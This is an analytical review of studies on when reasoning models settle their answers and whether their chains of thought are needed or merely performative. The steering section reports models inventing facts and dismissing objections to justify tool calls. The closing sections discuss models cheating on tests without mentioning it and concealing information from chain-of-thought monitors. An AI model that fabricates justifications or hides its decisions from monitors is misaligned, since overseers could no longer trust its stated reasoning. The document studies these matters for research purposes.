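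If both conditions kept the later text, the test would still be unfair, because the model could copy the correct answer from the end even if the derivation was full of errors. The derivation would then look idle. Altering an early step and letting the model write the rest of the chain itself would be more informative. If the model corrected the error, the checking in the later text would have a use that neither condition can detect.

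### Words of doubt

Models often write "wait" or "but let me check" after their answer has settled by the forced-answer test. This could be a habit of style or a sign of real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step in which the model corrected itself, had a sudden insight or reconsidered. In 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. The monitor marked 2.0% of steps in those chains, compared with 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

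By their own counts, these turns are still about half as common in steady chains as in chains with large shifts in the probe's prediction, though they write in the abstract that the turns occur "almost exclusively" in the latter. They also found no consistent link between when the shifts and the turns happen. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift as it did otherwise, but not on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the size of the window.

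Scalena and colleagues found that sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often before the boundary as after it. In Qwen3-14B, about 12% of sentences began with "but" both before and after it. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' result, because they compared different chains, whereas Scalena and colleagues compared parts of the same chain. Such words may be more common throughout a chain when the question is hard for the model. If so, a reader could use them to guess which questions were hard for a model, but not to find where its answer settled.

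### What early stopping costs

If removing the text after a certain point doesn't change the answer, stopping there should save tokens without lowering accuracy. All three groups tested this by using probes to decide when to stop.

Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond in their abstract, but 68% and 50% in the body. Both pairs could be correct, because the savings depend on how confident the probe must be before the model stops. The figures in the body use thresholds of 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux and 80% on GPQA-Diamond, each of which preserved 97% of R1's accuracy. So even on the questions where Boppana and colleagues consider the reasoning genuine, R1 could often stop halfway through, though it still had to write the first half.

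Datta and colleagues found that accuracy can fall quickly as more tokens are cut. On mathematics, probes trained for that task cut Qwen3-4B's tokens by 41% and lowered its accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Cutting 58% lowered accuracy by 20.5 points. On multiple-choice questions, cutting 55% lowered it by only 4.1 points.

Scalena and colleagues write in their abstract that stopping at the boundary can shorten chains by up to 55% with "negligible impact" on performance. For GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, stopping the first time the probe detected a settled answer saved 39% of the tokens but reduced accuracy to 89% of its original level. Waiting for five such detections in a row saved 26% and preserved 98% of the accuracy. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, and stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens. A probe that stops too early on even a few questions can reduce accuracy more than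 the average position of the boundary would suggest.

### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning mainly to easy questions. Scalena and colleagues argue that the model family matters more, since Gemma's boundary came early on all four question sets and GPT-OSS 20B's came much later.

The two groups measured different things on different samples. Scalena and colleagues dropped every question that a model could answer correctly without a chain of thought. Those are the questions where the model is most likely to have an answer from the start, and they make up much of what Boppana and colleagues call easy. Dropping them removes much of the effect of difficulty from the comparison.

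Scalena and colleagues also express the boundary as a share of the whole chain, and that share depends on how much a model writes afterwards. Suppose two models reach the boundary after 500 tokens, then one writes 500 more and the other 2,000 more. Their boundaries lie at 50% and 20%. Gemma's early boundary could mean that the model reaches answers quickly, checks them at length, or both.

Datta and colleagues tested the same four tasks with every model, so their unsmoothed results allow a direct comparison. One can average over the six set-ups to compare tasks, or over the four tasks to compare set-ups:

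| | Range between tasks | Range between set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Answer never changed | 18–95% | 57–65% |
| Tokens after the last change | 38–43% | 32–46% |

Whether an answer changes at all depends almost entirely on the task. The share of the chain that comes after the last change varies more between set-ups than between tasks. The second row appears to leave out chains in which the answer never changed, since its figures for choosing a tool would otherwise be far higher. Individual combinations of task and set-up differ considerably from these averages. On search queries, the share of tokens after the last change ranges from 16% to 65%.

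The same model can write much more after its answer last changes when its reasoning effort is set higher. On mathematics, GPT-OSS 20B wrote 307 tokens after that point at medium effort and 824 at high effort. Both groups therefore seem to be partly right. The question largely determines whether a model needs its chain to reach an answer, and the model's training or setup largely determines how long it keeps writing afterwards.

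### Arithmetic with known steps

"Difficulty" covers missing knowledge as well as long calculations, and the results on Humanity's Last Exam and the AIME suggest that these have opposite effects. Researchers can separate them by constructing problems from a known number of simple steps. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, used arithmetic of this kind to study whether models determine the answer before the chain begins or while writing it. One of their problem types has two steps:

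$$b = d_1 \pm d_2, \qquad a = k \pm b,$$

where the model knows $k$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ and has to find $a$. The title of the published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, is also its conclusion: models work out the intermediate results as they write them.

Whether a model has to write down the steps of a problem depends on the model, not just on the number of steps. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that Qwen2.5-72B answered more than half of a set of five-step addition and subtraction problems without writing out the steps, while models with about 7 billion parameters could hardly answer multi-step problems this way.

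Kudo and colleagues based their conclusion partly on probes that failed to find intermediate results before the chain began. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that such failures are weak evidence. Merin used sets of prompts that were identical except for one digit, so any difference in a later vector had to come from that digit. A probe that compared prompts within a set identified the digit from the vector at the prompt's last token 79–88% of the time, on average, in three of the four models tested. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right at most 52% of the time, even after training on about 45,000 questions. So a probe can miss information that is present, and the low early accuracy of the probes on GPQA-Diamond does not prove that R1 had no answer at that point.

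Successful probes are ambiguous too. When the model had to answer a two-step problem directly, an ordinary probe on the vector at the last prompt token identified the intermediate result $b$ up to 58% of the time. But that vector also contains traces of the numbers used to compute $b$, so the probe may have been reading those rather than $b$ itself.

Merin therefore tested what the model used. Suppose the prompt has $k = 4$ and $b = 2 + 3$, so the answer is 9. If the model works out $b = 5$ while reading and carries it forward, then replacing its later vectors with those from a prompt where $b = 3$ should change the answer to 7. Merin replaced the vectors in every layer at all five positions between the equation for $b$ and the last token before the answer. The answer changed as predicted in only 0.2–0.3% of cases. When he replaced the vectors at one of the original numbers, it changed in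 88–90%.

For direct answers, this supports Kudo and colleagues, since the model does not seem to carry $b$ forward on its own. There may still be a weak early trace of the final answer. In pairs of prompts with different final answers, the same replacement made the model give the other prompt's answer 8% of the time, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. For problems solved with a written chain, Merin's method could not show when the model computes $b$.

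The model had answered all the problems in the replacement test correctly without writing any steps. If it had been forced to answer at the start of a chain, the problems would therefore have counted as settled before the first written word, although the model apparently did most of the calculation only when it had to answer.

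## Whether an early answer and needed reasoning can coexist

In some experiments, models have their final answer long before they stop writing, yet some problems seem to require the writing. A short argument concludes that both cannot be true of the same problem:

1. If a problem takes more serial steps than one forward pass allows, the model has not computed the right answer before it starts writing.
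2. If an answer is settled before the writing starts, the writing does not change it.
3. Writing that does not change the answer is idle.

Premises 2 and 3 alone imply that if the answer is settled at the start, the whole chain is idle. Premise 1 adds that if a problem is serial enough, we should expect the model to need the reasoning and not to settle the answer early.

If a model gives the right answer to a question when forced to reply at once, and gives the same answer after its full chain of thought, then by definition it did not need the chain to reach that answer. An early answer and needed reasoning can therefore coexist only if they apply to different things. For example, a model may need the chain for a task as a whole but not for one question it answers correctly by luck, or its early answer may cover only part of what the user asked for.

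### Right answers that one pass did not compute

The theorems behind premise 1 are about methods that work on every input, however long. A model can get one question right without such a method. The lecture slides *Quadratic Sieve* discuss a problem that the mathematician Carl Pomerance was given on his high-school maths team, which was to factor 8,051. It looks hard until one notices that

$$8{,}051 = 90^2 - 7^2 = (90-7)(90+7) = 83 \times 97.$$

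A model that immediately replies "83" may have guessed. If 8,051 is not prime, it has a prime factor below 90, and there are 24 such primes, so a blind guess among them would be right about 4% of the time. The model may instead have remembered the answer from a text like these slides, or copied it from a hint in the prompt. It may also have tested all 24 primes in parallel, which takes little depth because division is in TC0.

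An early answer that the model guessed, remembered or copied from a hint does not contradict premise 1, because the model did not compute it. Finding the right answer early is therefore not enough to show that one pass solved the problem. A simple check for recall is to change the numbers. A model that only remembers 83 has no stored answer for 8,633 (89 × 97), but one that tests primes in parallel can use the same method again. Removing a hint tests whether the model copied the answer from it. Reading the chain may not reveal the copying, since Esakkiraja and colleagues cite earlier work in which models relied on cues in the prompt without mentioning them in their explanations.

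Memory also raises a problem for the theory, because a large enough table of stored answers could replace any computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to conclude that a system does no serial reasoning just because such a table could replace it. They limit the size of circuits and, when practical decisions depend on the result, suggest counting only circuits that experts consider natural.

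High accuracy on long random lists of cup moves cannot be luck, because such lists are about as hard as the hardest ones. It could come from a shortcut, at least up to the length that the model's layers allow. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for shortcuts in transformers they had trained or fine-tuned to track shuffled objects. They worked out what different methods would leave in the model's internal vectors. By layer $l$, a model that goes through the list one move at a time would have the row after each of the first $l$ moves, while one that merges neighbouring moves would have the row after each of the first $2^l$. For 64 moves, six layers would give the first method 6 rows and the second all 64.

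Across models of different sizes and designs, the researchers found only merging, sometimes combined with a quick calculation of whether the shuffle is odd or even. They found no evidence that any model simulated the moves one by one. So the number of steps in a written solution is weak evidence of whether premise 1 applies. That depends on the number of serial steps in the quickest method the model has learned.

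One way to protect the premise is to define difficulty by what the model can do. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk about reading models' reasoning to detect misbehaviour, Korbak argues that transformers must use a chain of thought on "sufficiently difficult" tasks, meaning tasks that the model could not complete without one. This makes the claim true by definition and leaves open which tasks qualify. How hard people find a task is a poor guide, since GPT-6 Astra solves most of a set of competition problems without writing any steps.

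### Answers that are held but open to revision

If a "settled" answer is one the model keeps to the end, premise 2 is true by definition, but nobody can apply it until the chain is finished. The premise is false if "settled" only means that the model is confident in the answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer about a line of Python after a probe had given the wrong answer a 90% probability.

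Boppana and colleagues report that their probes' confidence closely tracked accuracy. If the probes were perfectly calibrated, one in ten answers they predicted with 90% confidence would differ from the final answer. The researchers selected 215 chains because confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, so these chains do not show that confident early answers last. Testing that would require counting how often the answer later changed among all chains that started above 90%.

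Even an answer that never changes may have been open to revision. Suppose a model guesses that 83 is a factor of 8,051, checks by division, finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, and keeps its guess. If it had guessed 79, the same check would have left a remainder of 72, and the model would have tried another number.

A small calculation shows how much such checks can contribute. Let $g$ be the share of questions on which the first guess is right, and assume that checking never makes the model drop a right guess. Let $c$ be the probability that it notices a wrong guess, and $r$ the probability that it then finds the right answer. Its accuracy with writing is

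$$g + (1-g)\,c\,r.$$

If $g$ is 40% and $cr$ is five sixths, accuracy rises to 90%. The model checks its guess on every question. The writing leaves a correct guess unchanged on 40% of questions and replaces a wrong answer with the right one on 50%. The writing is idle on some questions, but the model still needs to check its guesses, because its accuracy would stay at 40% if it stopped as soon as it had one.

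A defender of premise 2 could reply that a model able to revise its answer may not actually do so, and that a model with well-calibrated confidence could skip most checks. That is a fair point about efficiency, but it doesn't settle whether a check is genuine. Researchers could test this by replacing the guess of 83 with 79 and letting the model continue; if it approves 79 as well, it was not really checking the guess.

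Forcing a model to answer early can make its answer look more settled than it is. Scalena and colleagues point out that their test uses only the most probable answer at each point where the reasoning is cut off, so it misses steps that shift probability between answers without changing which is most probable. The forcing prompt also pushes the model to commit to an answer that it might otherwise have kept checking.

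### Writing that serves another purpose

Premise 3 is also true by definition if "idle" means only that the later text does not change the final answer. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that such text is useless. They suggest, but did not test, that text written after an answer has stabilised might adjust the model's confidence, help it with follow-up questions, or affect its behaviour when tokens are drawn at random. It might also have served some purpose during training, which they did not test either.

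The effect on confidence is easy to illustrate. Suppose a model's guesses at a factor are right 40% of the time, and its written multiplication confirms 99% of right guesses and 1% of wrong ones. After a successful check, the probability that the guess is right is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.99}{0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0.01} \approx 98.5\%.$$

The check leaves the answer unchanged but makes it much safer to rely on. If the model is allowed to say that it does not know, the check can also determine whether it gives the answer at all. An experiment that forces an answer at each point where it cuts off the reasoning removes the option of saying "I don't know".

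Users often want more than a short answer. A request to prove that 8,051 is not prime already states the conclusion, so the user is asking for the factors. No single multiplication can show that 8,053 is prime. A model might correctly say "prime" at once, but to prove it by trial division it would still have to write out 24 divisions. Similarly, a programmer may know at once which algorithm to use and still have to work out every line of the code.

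Proof exercises are the clearest examples of an early answer alongside needed reasoning on hard problems, because most exercises that begin with "prove that" state the conclusion. One could object that the proof is the real answer and that the model had not settled it early. This objection preserves the argument that an early answer leaves later reasoning idle, but it limits what the experiments can show, because nearly all of them track a letter, a number or a yes-or-no choice. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that long tasks with tools, where the final answer is less clearly defined, may have no single point at which the model commits.

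The tokens of a written proof pass through the model one after another, as those of a chain of thought do, so a model could work out a proof while writing its reply. Even if the chain before the reply added nothing, the model might still have been unable to produce the proof in one pass.

### An answer settled in part

The cups show how one pass can settle part of an answer, namely whether the whole shuffle is odd or even. If $\epsilon$ is 1 for an odd move and 0 for an even one, the whole list has the parity

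$$\epsilon(a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n) = \epsilon(a_1) + \epsilon(a_2) + \dots + \epsilon(a_n) \pmod 2.$$

The order of the moves doesn't affect the parity, so a model can compute it without tracking the cups. Some of the models that Li, Guo and Andreas studied computed the parity in a fixed number of layers, which reduced the 120 possible final rows to 60. These models then merged moves to determine which of the 60 was correct.

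To distinguish this method from plain merging, the researchers changed the first move in a list and copied internal vectors from the original run into the new one, layer by layer. If the change preserved the parity, a model using this method should pass information about the first move along the list in ever larger jumps, as in plain merging. If the change switched the parity, part of that information should reach the last position within the first few layers. Which method a model learned depended largely on chance, though the researchers could influence it with a preliminary training task. The method sometimes mattered on longer lists, because models that started from parity seemed to have difficulty learning a robust way to merge the rest.

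Parity supplies only one of the roughly 6.9 bits needed to identify one of the 120 rows. It does not help at all in determining whether cup A is in position 1, because the answer is yes for 12 of the 60 even rows and 12 of the 60 odd ones.

Knowing the parity of the whole list could still simplify the written steps, because the chain would only have to track three of the cups. Once their final positions are known, only two arrangements are possible, one odd and one even, so the parity determines where the other two cups are. The model could then write tokens with 60 possible values instead of 120, though it might still need as many tokens. Li, Guo and Andreas did not test this, since their models did the remaining work across layers instead of in writing. Still, a probe could read part of the final answer perfectly before the first written step while the model still needed its chain to find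 the rest.

### An answer settled midway

The three premises also apply to any later point in a chain. If the model could already give the right answer at that point, it did not need the rest of the text to reach that answer, though it may have needed the text before that point.

The models needed every chain in the sample that Scalena and colleagues analysed, but most of the tokens in Gemma's chains came after the answer had stabilised, according to the forced-answer test. The answer may have been available slightly earlier, because the researchers cut the chains only at the ends of sentences.

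In a chain of this sort, the early steps are needed but the last ones may not be. A model that can merge the last 60 of 600 cup moves can stop writing after move 540, but not after move 1. The late steps may look just like the early ones, each with one move and one new row, so a reader could not tell from the text where the steps stopped being needed.

### A chain that supports a fixed conclusion

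Sometimes the conclusion comes first and the text argues for it. Esakkiraja and colleagues produced this situation artificially by steering models towards or away from calling a tool. To find out how the reasoning adapted, they had two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each steered chain with the original and put it into one of six categories. Adding up the cases in which steering changed the choice and both judges agreed, over both models and both benchmarks, gives these totals:

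| How the steered chain differed | Call induced | Call suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, settings or user wishes | 108 | 4 |
| Mentioned an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Argued smoothly for the new choice | 1 | 23 |
| Hedged or reconsidered much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between the choices | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

When steering induced a tool call, the model nearly always invented a reason or dismissed an objection in its chain of thought. This was rare when steering suppressed a call, probably because the model has to supply something missing to call an unsuitable tool but only has to find a doubt to avoid a suitable one. In one example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, Qwen3-4B searched for one. With steering, it wrote that the city name might need a state after it and asked for more information.

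The model usually wrote more when steering changed its choice. When steering induced a tool call from Qwen3-4B on the When2Call benchmark, the average chain grew from 420 to 735 tokens. When steering failed to change the choice, chains stayed at about 157 tokens. Steering also worked less well with reasoning off, so the text may have helped it change the choice.

This text was hardly idle if it helped change the choice. But it wasn't needed reasoning either when the resulting call was wrong, as when a request for "Baby Shark" ended in a change of volume. The three-premise argument leaves out the possibility that writing can lead a model away from the right answer.

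The experiment tested two small models on a choice that takes few serial steps. A wrong conclusion is harder to support on a long serial problem. If a model has settled on the wrong final row of cups and writes out the row after every move, at least one row cannot follow from the one before, and a reader can find the error by checking each move. If the conclusion is right, the chain may contain no error, whether or not the model used the chain to reach it.

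### How many answers can stay the same

Accuracy with and without a chain limits how many answers can have stayed the same throughout. The following bound is this text's own calculation. As before, $a$ is the accuracy with a chain and $b$ the accuracy without one. Let $p$ be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the chain, and $q$ the share that it gets right only without it. All other questions are right both times or wrong both times, so

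$$a - b = p - q.$$

The answer must have changed on every question counted in $p$ or $q$. If $u$ is the share of answers that never change, then

$$u \le 1 - p - q = 1 - (a-b) - 2q \le 1 - (a-b).$$

If accuracy rises from 40% to 90%, at least half of the answers must have changed. The share that changed at some point may be higher, because the model can also replace one wrong answer with another, or drop an answer and later return to it.

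Datta and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B are consistent with this bound. On mathematics, where the chain raised accuracy by at least 60 percentage points, at most 40% of the answers could have stayed the same, and they measured 19%. The bound is less useful when accuracy hardly changes. On LogiQA, where accuracy rose by one point, it allows 99% of the answers to stay the same, although many changed. The bound also requires $b$ to come from the same forced-answer test used at the first point in the chain, since a different prompt could produce different first answers.

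Tian and Pearl show in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) that the limits on $p$ given earlier, at least $a-b$ and at most $1-b$, also apply to questions such as whether exposure to a substance caused a patient's disease. In the example, these limits put $p$ between 50% and 60%, and it is exactly 50% if writing the chain never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Dividing by the accuracy of 90% shows that 56–67% of the model's right answers depended on the chain. Any given right answer therefore more likely than not depended on it, but the averages do not identify which ones did.

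In medicine, this uncertainty is hard to remove because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the exposure. Researchers can, however, run a model on the same question with and without a chain of thought. If the model always writes its most probable token, they can count $p$ and $q$ directly. If it draws tokens at random, they have to repeat each question many times. Publishing results for individual questions would therefore resolve much of the uncertainty that benchmark averages leave.

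### One average for two kinds of question

Two invented benchmarks have 100 questions each. In the first, the model always answers 40 questions correctly with or without a chain of thought, answers 50 correctly only with one, and never gets the other 10 right. In the second, the model gets each question right in 40% of attempts without a chain of thought and 90% of attempts with one, and the two results are independent.

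| | Mixed questions | Similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a chain | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy with a chain | 90% | 90% |
| Right only with the chain | 50% | 54% |
| Questions right without a chain in repeated runs | The same 40 each time | Different ones each time |

The averages are identical. On the mixed benchmark, a researcher who studied only the 40 known questions would find early answers and idle chains of thought, while one who studied only the 50 harder questions would find that the model needed to write out its reasoning. Each finding would be correct for the questions studied but would not hold for the whole benchmark.

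Changing the mix of questions can also change the result, even if the model stays the same. If 25 of the harder questions were replaced with questions the model could already answer without writing, the gain from writing would fall from 50 points to 25. The questions on the second benchmark can't be separated into two groups, because a right first answer is luck and the model may get the same question wrong on the next attempt.

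### What a reader may conclude from a chain

Korbak believes researchers have overstated how often chains of thought misrepresent a model's reasoning, because they focus too much on tasks that do not require a chain of thought. The difference Boppana and colleagues found between recall questions and harder ones gives this some support. If a model reliably fails without its chain of thought and succeeds with it, something in the text contributes to the answer, so the text is a reasonable place to look for how the model reached that answer.

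The text may still leave out much of the process. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a readable point in a computation as a snapshot of part of its state, far short of an explanation of the method. For example, a row of cups shows where the cups are but not how the model found them. They add that chains of thought often explain more than this, because models learn from people who wrote out their reasoning. They also cite experiments in which models struggled to hide information from a monitor on tasks they could do well only with a chain. However, training could weaken this evidence, since a transformer can in theory conceal messages in text that looks normal.

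A long task can also include short decisions. A model may need hundreds of written steps to produce a program, but only a single forward pass to decide whether to cheat on one of the program's tests. So even if the model has to write out its reasoning to complete the task, the text may not mention that decision. Korbak's second argument, however, is that models tend to write down their plans even when they don't have to, and often fail to leave information out when told to. This describes current models, and the limit on serial depth does not guarantee that it will continue.

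However, an answer that was available early is a good reason not to treat the text as a record of when the model reached it. Boppana and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how reasoning models are trained. Training mainly rewards right answers, which usually favours relevant and truthful text, but it does little to encourage the model to be brief or to state its conclusion as soon as it has one. They acknowledge that this does not explain chains that justify a conclusion after the fact. An early answer on a recall question also provides little evidence about problems that the model cannot solve without writing.

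Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought may be "at best, a misleading indicator" of why a model made a decision. Their results support that warning for decisions like the ones they steered, but not for long calculations. They propose that training could penalise a model when a probe can confidently predict its decision before it starts reasoning. Such a penalty would also discourage early decisions that are obviously right, such as not calling a tool when none is available.

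Evidence that an answer is right may not show how the model found it. If a chain contains the equation 8,051 = 90² − 7², anyone can verify that 90 − 7 = 83 is a factor, but the model may have recalled 83 and added the squares afterwards. A better test of the method is a number for which different methods take very different amounts of work, such as 8,057 = 7 × 1,151. Dividing by primes in order reaches 7 on the fourth attempt, while trying squares from 90² upwards succeeds only on the 490th, at 579² − 572². If the model finds this factor just as quickly and its chain again presents the squares as the method, the proof is correct, but the model probably found the factor another way.
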